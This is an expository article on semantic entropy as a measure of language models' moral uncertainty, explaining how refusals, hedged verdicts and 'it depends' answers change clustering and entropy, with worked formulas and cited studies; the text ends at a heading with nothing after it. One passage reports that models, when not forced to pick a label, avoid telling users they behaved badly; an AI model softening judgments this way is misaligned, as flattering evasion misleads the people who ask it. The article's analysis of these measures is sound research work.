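# Refusals, hedges and "it depends" answers in semantic-entropy measures of a language model's moral uncertainty

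## How semantic entropy is measured on a moral question

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. A researcher asks the model the question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as the groups increase in number and become more equal in size. Researchers developed the measure to detect made-up answers to factual questions and have since applied it to moral ones. Many answers to moral questions take no side, so the entropy depends on how the researcher counts them.

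### Why one answer is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and, in ordinary use, picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A single "yes, that is wrong" is therefore one sample from the model's distribution of answers, and a reader cannot tell from it whether the model would answer "wrong" 99 times in 100 or 55 times in 100.

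Models differ in how consistently they answer the same moral question. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each post three times to each of four models, all since superseded. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Asking each model only once would have hidden this difference, because both sets of verdicts would have looked equally definite.

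### From ten answers to one number

Comparing the answers word for word would not work, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* to measure how much answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording.

The researcher first samples answers by sending the model the same question, typically ten times, and changing only the random seed. The sampling temperature, which controls how much likely tokens dominate, is usually 1, so the model's probabilities are unchanged.

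The next step is to group the answers into semantic clusters. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The test takes the question into account. "Paris" on its own states nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails, and is entailed by, "The capital of France is Paris." A second language model makes these judgements, and Kuhn and colleagues used a small one trained specifically to recognise entailment. The program takes the answers in turn, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and opens a new cluster when it finds no match. The test works better for short statements of fact than for answers that decline to assert anything.

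The researcher then turns the clusters into shares. If $N$ is the number of answers and $n_k$ the number in cluster $k$, the share of that cluster is $p_k = n_k/N$. Where the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can add those up instead of counting answers. Counting needs no access to the inside of the model, and in factual tests it does about as well. The last step is Shannon's formula for entropy:

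$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters, and the base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. $-\log_2 p_k$ measures how surprising an answer from cluster $k$ would be. It is 0 bits if every answer falls in that cluster, 1 bit if half do, and 2 bits if a quarter do. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when the clusters are equal in size, which is 1 bit for two clusters and 1.585 bits for three.

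Suppose a model calls an act "wrong" nine times and "not wrong" once. Then

$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

When one answer in ten disagrees with the rest, semantic entropy is nearly half its two-cluster maximum. Entropy rises steeply as the minority's share increases from zero, so a small minority affects it more than one might expect.

The same figure appears in an example from Kuhn and colleagues, in which a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Putting the first two in one cluster gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.469 bits. Clustering alone therefore removes about two thirds of the measured uncertainty, and deciding which answers belong together is much harder on moral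 questions.

Ten answers is also a small sample. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), McCabe, Melamed and colleagues compared entropies from samples of typical size with a reference value computed from a hundred answers, and found that the small samples underestimated entropy on average. Small samples often miss rare meanings. If a model answers "not wrong" one time in ten and "wrong" otherwise, about 35% of ten-answer samples will contain only "wrong" answers ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$) and have a measured entropy of zero. Small differences between entropies measured from ten answers therefore deserve little weight.

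### A measure built for factual errors

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in the sense that they depend on an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly name one mutation of the KRAS protein the first time and name a different mutation the next. The idea is that a model that invents an answer will probably invent a different one when asked again, so its answers will vary in meaning.

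Farquhar and colleagues needed questions with known answers to test this. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and ordinary entropy over wordings scored 0.691. They point out that semantic entropy misses errors a model repeats every time, because the answers then don't vary in meaning. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) count measuring uncertainty over meanings among the mature and well-benchmarked methods for single questions.

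A contested moral question has no answer key, so nobody can run that test on it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that correctness is undefined in normative judgement, and that a varying verdict cannot simply be a poor estimate of a known truth. They instead tested whether entropy predicts how often a verdict flips when the post is altered. For 200 of their posts, they drew fifteen verdicts from each model, computed the entropy from fourteen, and used the remaining one as the baseline. They then altered the posts with cosmetic edits, changes in the narrator's point of view and short persuasive additions, and counted how often the verdict flipped. On a scale from 0 to 1, posts with an entropy of about 0.05 had a predicted flip rate of 15 to 25%, depending on the model, and posts at 0.4 had one of 35 to 55%. This is decent evidence that entropy tracks how easily a moral verdict changes, but it is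 no evidence about whether the verdict was right.

Variety in a model's answers is an unreliable sign of error even outside ethics. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) contrasts "What is the capital of France?" with "What is a date?". The first has one right answer, so a model that gives several different answers must be getting some wrong. The second has several good answers, since a date may be a fruit, a day in the calendar or an evening out. Two of the paper's hypothetical systems spread their answers equally widely over many meanings and both get the maximum entropy, though one gives only sensible answers and the other includes bad ones. Another system returns mostly the same nonsense and gets a low entropy.

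Ilia and Aziz propose having a judge decide whether each sampled answer is adequate to the question, then reporting the share that is. In tests with OPT, an older family of open models, this share predicted errors better than semantic entropy did on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. They list differing perspectives and beliefs among the sources of legitimate variety, so their argument clearly applies to moral questions. Their method works less well on them, because a judge would have to decide which verdicts on a disputed moral question are adequate, and a judge who accepted every defensible verdict would give nearly all models a score close to 1. Entropy therefore remains useful for describing how a model's moral answers vary, as long as a high value isn't taken as evidence of a mistake.

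### Splitting the total into two parts

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of semantic entropy on moral questions. It tested 28 models on 687 scenarios in which one action was clearly preferable and 680 in which neither was, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother to die. It computed the entropy of each model's choices between two actions. It presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options, because a model's choice may depend on the form. Pooling the answers from all six forms gives the total entropy, which can be high because the model's choices vary within a form or because they change from one form to another.

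Imagine one model that answers "wrong" half the time and "not wrong" half the time, whichever of two wordings it receives. Imagine another that always answers "wrong" to the first wording and always "not wrong" to the second. The pooled answers of both split evenly and both have a total entropy of 1 bit, yet the second model never wavers once the wording is fixed. A standard identity separates the two cases. Write $Y$ for the cluster an answer falls into and $W$ for whatever the researcher varies:

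$$H(Y) = \mathbb{E}_W[H(Y \mid W)] + I(Y;W)$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the answers with $W$ held fixed. The second is the mutual information between the answer and $W$, which is how much knowing $W$ reduces uncertainty about the answer. The first model's one bit of entropy is entirely in the first term, and the second model's is entirely in the second term. Mutual information cannot be negative, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) prove a general version that holds for any $W$ in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*.

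The drawback of this generality is that the second term's meaning depends entirely on the choice of $W$. When $W$ is the question form, the first term is the within-form part and the second is the between-form part. Scherrer and colleagues report the within-form part directly and report one minus the between-form part as a consistency score.

Other studies vary the scenario. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) applied the identity to 32 open models choosing between two collision paths for a self-driving car with failed brakes. Their mutual information measures how much a model's choices differ from one dilemma to the next. A model that always spared the younger group would choose the first path half the time if the younger people stood equally often on either side. Its total entropy would be 1 bit, all of it mutual information, even though the model was certain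 in every case. Mutual information therefore measures something different in this study than in the one by Scherrer and colleagues.

Many researchers also label the two terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model lacks. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with the questions of whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the second answer in a dictionary.

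Which term counts as epistemic and which as aleatoric again depends on $W$. In the standard approach, the researcher trains several copies of a model that differ in their parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The mutual information, which measures disagreement between the copies, counts as epistemic, and the copies' average entropy counts as aleatoric. Training many copies of a large language model is too expensive, so Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept one model and varied the question in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. For example, they add clarifications that name a country to the question "Who is the president of this country?" If the answers change with the clarification, the original question was ambiguous, so the equation stays the same but the mutual information now counts as aleatoric and the average entropy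 as roughly epistemic.

Neither reading carries over cleanly to rewordings of a moral question, because two wordings of the same dilemma are neither two interpretations of it nor two models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also concede that "reducible" uncertainty is not sharply defined, since extra information about a case can resolve what looked like irreducible chance. Whether a lie is wrong may become clearer with more detail about the circumstances, or may stay open because people weigh honesty and kindness differently. The terms "within-form" and "between-form" describe only where the spread appears, not what causes it.

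### Answers with and without a verdict

So far we have assumed that each answer takes a side. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their models only the unaltered text of a post, with no instruction to judge, 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict. Under two prompts that required a label, the shares were 0.2% and 2.0%. But people who bring a moral problem to a chatbot seldom give it a list of labels to choose from.

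A verdict is an answer that takes a side on the question asked. Moral answers that don't take a side on it, or do so only with reservations, come in four main kinds, shown here with invented replies to "Is it wrong to lie to a dying friend to spare them distress?"

| Kind of answer | Example | Verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't make that judgement for you." | No |
| Context-dependent answer | "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth." | No |
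| Both-sides summary | "Some people put honesty first, while others think kindness matters more at the end of life." | No |
| Hedged verdict | "It is usually wrong, though not always." | Yes |

Real answers can fall between these categories. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a study of a small open model from Meta, codes 31 replies to trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it. One reply left the decision to "individual moral and ethical perspectives", and the paper codes it as making no choice. Another said there was no one right answer, then set out what it called a strong utilitarian argument for diverting the trolley. The paper also codes this reply as making no choice but marks it as borderline, and a different coder could reasonably have called it a hedged verdict.

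Suppose a model answers the question about the dying friend ten times. Five answers say that the lie is wrong, one says that it is not wrong, and four give no verdict. The six verdicts are easy to classify. Researchers can treat the other four answers in three ways, and the entropy of the whole sample depends on which they choose.

The own-category rule counts non-verdict answers as one more category alongside the verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did this with its models' occasional refusals to take a clear stance. The splitting rule divides each non-verdict answer among the verdicts, by default equally, so it counts half towards "wrong" and half towards "not wrong". The exclusion rule drops the non-verdict answers and computes the entropy of the remaining six verdicts.

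## What the grouping step does with answers that give no verdict

All three counting rules apply only after the verdicts have been separated from the answers that give no verdict. The standard grouping program does not do this. It compares answers two at a time and checks whether they mean the same thing, so it groups a refusal, an "it depends" or a both-sides summary according to how that answer compares with the rest of the sample.

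### Two-way entailment, pair by pair

The entailment classifier, a small model that compares two answers, runs once in each direction and returns one of three labels: "entailment", "contradiction" if the two answers cannot both be true, or "neutral" for everything else. Kuhn and colleagues group two answers together only if both runs return "entailment". This strict setting keeps unrelated answers separate, as it does contradictory ones.

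Farquhar and colleagues also used a looser setting in one experiment, which checked individual facts in biographies, because the small classifier they used there tended to miss some real matches. The looser setting groups two answers if at least one run returns "entailment" and neither returns "contradiction", so two answers that are neutral in both directions still stay in separate groups.

The table below applies both settings to invented answers about lying to a dying friend. The entries are based on what the sentences mean, and a real classifier will sometimes give different results.

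| Pair of answers | Relation | Strict | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is wrong." / "It is not wrong." | Contradiction | Apart | Apart |
| "It is wrong." / "It is usually wrong, though not always." | Unclear | Apart | Unclear |
| "It is wrong." / "I can't make that judgement for you." | Neutral | Apart | Apart |
| "It is wrong." / "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth." | Neutral or contradiction | Apart | Apart |
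| "I can't make that judgement for you." / "Some people put honesty first, while others put kindness first." | Neutral | Apart | Apart |
| "It depends on the circumstances." / "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth." | The specific answer entails the general one | Apart | Together |
| "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth." / "It depends on how long your friend has left." | Neutral | Apart | Apart |
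| A both-sides summary / the same summary with one more view added | The longer answer entails the shorter one | Apart | Together |

Under both settings, the program puts every non-verdict answer in the table in a separate cluster from the verdicts. To that extent it follows the own-category rule, even if the researcher never chose it. But it also separates the non-verdict answers from one another. A refusal, a both-sides summary and an "it depends" are about different things, so none entails another. Two "it depends" answers that name different conditions don't entail each other either.

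The grouping step can split similar verdicts in the same way. Suppose a model answers "It is wrong" five times and "It is usually wrong, though not always" five times. The strict setting puts the hedged verdicts in their own cluster, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a model that splits evenly between opposite verdicts. Under the looser setting, the result depends on whether the classifier treats "It is wrong" as a rule without exceptions.

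Both-sides summaries are the hardest to group because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues note that semantic entropy works most naturally on sentences that express a single proposition, and that longer passages may agree only in part. The classifier can also miss complete agreement. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens to ice as it heats up, which fail the two-way test because they order the information differently. Two summaries that give the same arguments in opposite orders could easily fail for the same reason.

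### The same verdicts, 0.8 bits apart

Recall the ten answers about the dying friend, of which five say "wrong", one says "not wrong" and four give no verdict. If the four share a cluster, the entropy is

$$H = -(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) = 0.500 + 0.332 + 0.529 = 1.361 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose that each of the four is an "it depends" that names a different condition: whether the friend has asked to know, how long they have left, whether they have affairs to settle, and whether they are likely to find out anyway. None of these entails another, so each answer stands alone and the sample has six clusters:

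$$H = -(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 5 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1) = 0.500 + 1.661 = 2.161 \text{ bits}$$

The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the extra 0.8 bits come entirely from splitting the non-verdict answers into four clusters. Splitting a cluster with share $q$ into $m$ equal parts adds $q\log_2 m$ bits, which here is $0.4 \times \log_2 4 = 0.8$.

This can reverse a comparison between models. A model that answers "wrong" six times and gives four different "it depends" answers has an entropy of 1.771 bits, although it never answers "not wrong". A model that answers "wrong" five times and "not wrong" five times has an entropy of 1 bit. Anyone who read these figures as moral uncertainty would conclude that the second model is more certain, even though it gives contradictory verdicts.

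Corrections for small samples can make the problem worse, because they treat answers that occur only once as a sign of meanings the sample missed. One estimator that McCabe and colleagues build on multiplies the number of clusters by $N/(N - f_1)$, where $f_1$ is the number of clusters with a single answer. In the example, it estimates about 3.3 possible meanings if the four answers share a cluster and 12 if they each form their own.

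Factual questions have a milder version of the same fault. Farquhar and colleagues report that a Llama 2 model, when asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put the two answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the model as confabulating. They comment that the difference was probably irrelevant in that context and that clustering takes judgement. Similarly, "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know" is a more specific version of "It depends on the circumstances". The two answers should be kept apart if a study measures which considerations a model raises, but grouped together if it measures whether the model takes sides.

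### When the order of the answers matters

Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of a cluster, normally the first. They justify this by arguing that sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. They acknowledge that classifier errors can violate transitivity, and that the clusters may then depend on the order of the answers. They say that this caused no noticeable problem in practice, but the answers they grouped were short and factual.

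Matching under the looser setting isn't transitive even with a perfect classifier, so the entropy can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the four non-verdict answers are one "It depends on the circumstances" and three that each name a different condition. The three specific answers all entail the general one, but they don't entail each other. If the general answer comes first, the specific ones all match it and the four share a cluster, which gives an entropy of 1.361 bits. If a specific answer comes first, the general answer joins its cluster, but the other two specific answers don't match that cluster's first member and each form their own cluster. The entropy of the same ten answers is then 1.961 bits.

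The strict setting avoids this particular problem because a general and a specific "it depends" never match in both directions. Each of the four answers forms its own group, and the entropy is 2.161 bits whatever order the answers come in. So the choice is between a setting that always splits such answers and one that sometimes merges them by accident.

### What the original studies did with refusals

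Kuhn and colleagues do not discuss refusals. They tested OPT models on trivia questions and questions about a short text. The models had only been pre-trained, without the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant.

Farquhar and colleagues rarely saw refusals from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, but often saw them from GPT-4 in the biography experiment. To handle these, they ignored the clusters and set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This is most like the splitting rule, since it treats a lack of answers as a sign that the model is unsure. That assumption is reasonable for an obscure person's biography, where a model that replies "unknown" probably lacks the fact.

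The rule transfers badly to moral questions. It would miss "I can't make that judgement for you", which contains none of the four expressions, and would wrongly count "It is unclear to me how anyone could defend this" as a refusal, because it contains one of them even though it clearly expresses a judgement. The rule also has a sharp threshold: five refusals in ten answers would have no special effect, but six would raise the entropy to its maximum.

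The prompt also reduced hedging before the grouping step. Farquhar and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer in as few words as possible, because it otherwise tended to give long and heavily hedged answers. This makes sense when the answer is a name or a date. In a moral study, the same instruction would probably discourage many of the context-dependent answers and both-sides summaries the model would normally give, and the researcher could not tell from the entropy how many were missing.

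### Grouping by instruction or by distance

A general-purpose language model can replace the small entailment classifier. For their sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether one entailed the other. They found that its labels agreed well with human raters'. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, had GPT-5-mini do the whole grouping for open-ended answers to medical exam questions, then reviewed the groups by hand. They report that the model agreed with a clinician 89% of the time on whether answers were correct, but judging correctness is a different task from grouping answers.

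When a prompted model does the grouping, the wording of its instructions largely determines how it groups the "it depends" answers. It will probably put "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know" with "It depends on how long your friend has left" if it is told to group answers that reach the same conclusion, but keep them apart if the reasons must also match. In the ten-answer example, grouping such answers together again gives 1.361 bits, and keeping them apart gives 2.161. The first instruction also leaves open whether a refusal, which reaches no conclusion, belongs with an "it depends". A researcher can settle all of this by describing each kind of answer in the instructions. If the study publishes those instructions, readers can see what the entropy counts.

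Another method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups answers by distance. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) builds each cluster around a medoid, an actual answer that represents the rest. The program tries different numbers of clusters, rejects any grouping with a cluster that is too spread out, and then looks for clusters that are compact and well separated. A reader can inspect the medoids to see roughly what each cluster contains. On factual questions, the method predicted errors about as well as entailment clustering.

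Grouping answers by their embeddings has three drawbacks for moral questions. First, whether two "it depends" answers stay together depends on a limit on each cluster's spread. Raveendran and colleagues choose this limit by testing which value best separates correct from incorrect answers, but a contested moral question has no correct answers, so the researcher would have to reuse a limit from factual questions or pick one by hand. Second, the program starts its search at two clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical, so it may split ten differently worded versions of the same "it depends" and give them a positive entropy when it should be zero. Third, "It is wrong" and "It is not wrong" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may place these opposite verdicts closer together than two ways of saying "it depends".

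### How reliably software recognises a non-verdict answer

The published accuracy figures for entailment clustering come from factual questions. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two datasets, and their classifier correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing in 92.7% of cases for trivia questions and about 95% for questions about a given text. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, many answers were nonsense and accuracy fell to 61%. This drop shows how much the classifier depends on clear, short statements, whereas a both-sides summary is long and makes several statements.

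Recognising refusals is a separate task, and Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, measured how well software does it. The MARO system answers questions from 245 Korean policy reports. The reports contain no answer to ten of the hundred test questions, so the system should refuse those. The researchers sorted replies into answers, clean refusals and what they call hedges, which admit that the evidence is missing but offer something related. Asked for a city's 2024 budget for on-demand buses, for example, the system replied that the material did not state the figure, then described general bus subsidies from 2019 and 2020. A simpler comparison system refused all ten questions in every run, whereas MARO never refused cleanly and usually hedged.

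Human reviewers then recorded whether replies to these ten questions were refusals. The language model that graded the replies had also marked each one as an abstention or not, and it agreed with the reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases, little better than a coin toss. A set of fixed rules that distinguished refusals, hedges and answers agreed with them in 67 of the 80. The grading model had only a yes-or-no field, so it had to mark every hedge as either an abstention or not, which probably explains part of the difference.

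People can also misunderstand the task. One reviewer at first thought the item on refusals was about whether a refusal would be appropriate, rather than whether the reply was a refusal, and had to rate all ten questions again under clearer instructions. This confusion seems even more likely with moral questions, where coders may have strong views about whether a model should answer. Moral replies also have a version of the MARO hedge, such as "I can't judge your situation, but most people would think this was wrong," which one coder could call a refusal, another a both-sides summary and a third a verdict.

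In the ten-answer example, coding mistakes change the entropy much less than the 0.8 bits added by putting each "it depends" in its own cluster. Mistaking two of the four non-verdict answers for "wrong" lowers the entropy from 1.361 to 1.157 bits, and mistaking them for "not wrong" raises it to 1.485 bits. It therefore seems better to code every answer as a particular verdict or a kind of non-verdict answer, have people check a sample of the codes, and only then calculate entropy. The researcher can apply any of the three counting rules to the same codes, which isn't possible once an entailment program has scattered the non-verdict answers across unlabelled clusters.

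### Measures that allow for degrees

Every method described so far makes a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers belong together. Some researchers instead score how similar the answers are. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* measures uncertainty using the average similarity between pairs of embeddings, without forming clusters.

Kernel entropy keeps the link with Shannon's formula. The researcher gives each pair of answers a similarity score, here from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning, and arranges the scores in a square table with one row and one column per answer. Dividing the table by the number of answers and computing its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives a set of numbers that add up to 1, which take the place of the cluster shares:

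$$H_{\text{kernel}} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i$$

This is the von Neumann entropy used in quantum physics. If the scores are all 0 or 1 and divide the answers into non-overlapping clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the clusters' shares of the answers, and the result is ordinary semantic entropy.

Suppose half the answers say "wrong" and half say "it depends". Ordinary semantic entropy is 1 bit. If the two kinds of answer have a similarity of $s$, the table has two eigenvalues above zero, $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. With $s = 0.5$ these are 0.75 and 0.25, so

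$$H_{\text{kernel}} = -(0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25) = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy falls because the measure now treats "it depends" as partly similar to "wrong". At a similarity of 0.9, the entropy would be 0.286 bits.

Kernel entropy also reduces the fragmentation problem. Suppose the four different "it depends" answers in the sample have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0 to the verdicts. The kernel entropy is then 1.700 bits, between the 1.361 bits when those four answers form one cluster and the 2.161 bits when they form four. A small change in the estimated similarity produces a small change in the result.

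The similarity scores are hard to choose because nobody has an independent way to check whether "wrong" and "it depends" should score 0.5 or 0.2, and the choice matters as much as the choice of clusters did. The result is also harder to inspect. Raveendran and colleagues point out that kernel entropy can show that answers are diverse but not which groups exist or which answer represents each group. A reader therefore can't tell from the entropy whether the diversity comes from opposing verdicts or from varied ways of giving none.

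Semantic graph entropy (SaGE) is a graded measure of moral consistency. It compares the rules of thumb behind a model's answers to several rewordings of a moral question, using a graph whose links represent similarity. It handles answers that share a principle but differ in detail better than a strict entailment test does, but it measures whether answers agree, not whether any of them takes a side.

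Similarity scores do not distinguish a model that always says "it depends" from one that always says "wrong". In both cases all the scores are 1, the table's only nonzero eigenvalue is 1, and the kernel entropy is zero. Two-way entailment also gives zero for both, if the classifier recognises each model's answers as paraphrases of one another.

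## The case for counting them as a category of their own

The own-category rule puts every non-verdict answer to a question into one cluster and counts that cluster alongside the verdicts. If $q$ is the share of non-verdict answers and $H_V$ is the entropy of the verdicts alone, the entropy under this rule is

$$H_{\text{own}} = h(q) + (1-q)\,H_V, \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Here $h(q)$ measures how hard it is to predict whether the model will take a side. $H_V$ measures how much its verdicts vary when it does, and is weighted by how often it does. In the ten answers about the dying friend, $q$ is 0.4 and the verdicts split five to one. The two terms are 0.971 and 0.390 bits, which add up to the earlier total of 1.361. So about 70% of the entropy comes from the model sometimes taking a side and sometimes not. That share belongs in a measure of moral uncertainty only if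 giving no verdict is a real alternative to "wrong" and "not wrong".

### Suspending judgment as an answer

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is an attitude in its own right, distinct from belief and disbelief, and that it requires more than lacking a belief. Someone who has never heard of a quarrel between two strangers neither believes nor disbelieves that one of them behaved badly, but hasn't suspended judgment. Someone who has listened to both strangers and remains undecided has suspended judgment. On Friedman's account, this listener has an attitude towards the question itself, not towards either of its answers.

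Friedman's argument is a good reason not to convert every "I'm undecided" into half a vote for "wrong" and half for "not wrong", because it suggests that suspending judgment may not mean being about 50% confident. If it did mean that, "I'm undecided" would convey much the same as an even split between the two answers, and a separate category would add little. But suppose someone knows nothing about ten unrelated claims, gives each a probability of one half and suspends judgment on all of them. The probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024, yet the person could reasonably suspend judgment on that too. If so, suspending judgment is compatible with almost any level of confidence. The argument isn't decisive, since someone who equates suspending judgment with 50% confidence can answer that the person should simply disbelieve the combined claim.

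The own-category rule classifies texts, so it can be applied whether or not language models have attitudes. "I've weighed both sides and remain undecided" conveys something that neither verdict does. But the philosophical argument covers only some non-verdict answers. "I can't make that judgment for you" expresses no position on the question, not even an undecided one. "It depends on whether your friend has asked to know the truth" goes further than suspending judgment, because it names the fact that would settle the matter.

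That last kind of answer is the best argument for the own-category rule. A model that gives it ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent, and a user learns something from the answer. The own-category rule gives this model an entropy of zero, while the splitting rule would give it 1 bit, the same as a model that answers "wrong" five times and "not wrong" five times. A researcher who wants to know how stable a model's moral answers are should prefer the own-category rule.

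### What a "don't know" can reveal

Survey researchers face a similar choice when a respondent selects "don't know" instead of leaving a question blank. UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers' health, stores "Do not know" as a negative number, and researchers usually treat it as missing data. In *Beyond Missing Data*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2025) instead counted these answers for 502,234 participants and checked who later developed dementia.

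The more often people had answered "Do not know", the higher their risk of dementia-related disease. Compared with participants who had given that answer at most once, those who gave it two to four times developed the disease at 1.16 times the rate, those who gave it five to seven times at 1.40 times, and those who gave it more than seven times at 1.62 times. These figures are adjusted for age, income, habits and existing illness. The figure for the highest group stayed at 1.62 when the researchers left out diagnoses from the first two years, so it is less likely that the result merely reflects people who were already close to a diagnosis.

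An analyst who had discarded the "Do not know" answers would have lost this information. This is a good reason to keep non-verdict answers in the data, but a weaker reason to treat them all as the same answer. Lu and colleagues list possible causes including lack of knowledge, ambiguous wording, reluctance to disclose and difficulty remembering. They also counted answers across hundreds of questions, so their result describes the respondents and not any particular question. And they accept that the usual methods for missing data are essential when a researcher wants to know what the unanswered question was meant to measure. Someone who wants to know which verdict a model would give if pressed is in that position.

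### A "no verdict" label in a study of moral judgment

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted non-verdict answers as their own category in their study of Reddit quarrels. Their entropy formula covers five labels, which are four verdicts and "No Verdict". "No One At Fault" is one of the verdicts because it clears everyone involved. The table shows how often each verdict flipped after the researchers altered the post.

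| Label | What it covers | Verdict? | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No One At Fault | Nobody acted wrongly | Yes | 54.0% |
| All At Fault | Both sides acted wrongly | Yes | 50.6% |
| Self At Fault | The narrator acted wrongly | Yes | 29.8% |
| Other At Fault | The other party acted wrongly | Yes | 8.9% |
| No Verdict | A request for more information, or advice without a judgment | No | None stated |

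The order of these rates is more dependable than their exact size, because the paper elsewhere gives a rate of 30.2% for No One At Fault but still calls it the most fragile verdict. The order makes sense, since a small change in the story can easily turn "nobody did anything wrong" into blame for someone, while a verdict that blames only the other party leaves little room for doubt.

The correlation between a model's entropy on a post and its flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so entropy accounted for about 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates. The abstract gives a higher range for self-consistency, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower figures come from the analysis with a separate baseline verdict. GPT-4.1's correlation is probably low partly because its answers rarely varied, so there was little entropy to correlate with flip rates.

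This result supports measuring entropy over moral verdicts, but it hardly tests the own-category rule. The prompt required a label, and models seldom choose No Verdict when they have to pick one. With so few non-verdict answers, all three counting rules would have produced nearly the same entropies. A proper test would let the models reply freely and check whether entropy with the extra category predicts flips better than entropy without it.

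Even a category that no answer falls into can affect the published numbers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide each entropy by its maximum, which is $\log_2 5 = 2.322$ bits for five labels. A model that splits evenly between two verdicts has an entropy of 1 bit, so it scores 0.431 on their scale. If the four verdicts were the only labels, the maximum would be 2 bits and the same answers would score 0.5. Scores on this scale are comparable only between studies with the same number of categories.

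The replies to posts without instructions are better evidence for a separate category. When the models no longer had to choose a label, No Verdict rose to 21.0%, and the share of replies blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without that requirement, the models seem to avoid telling people that they behaved badly. A researcher who dropped the non-verdict answers would see the fall in blame but miss that many replies gave no verdict.

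The size of this category depends heavily on the coder. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies into the five labels. In a check on 59 replies, it put 40% of them under No Verdict, while the two human coders put only 15 to 19% there. Those replies were chosen to include many ambiguous ones, so the check can't be used to correct the 21.0% directly, but that figure is probably too high. Coding differences of this size matter for entropy. If a model's verdicts on a question were all the same, the entropy would be 0.971 bits with a non-verdict share of 40% and 0.658 bits with a share of 17%.

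### Flipping a coin for a kidney

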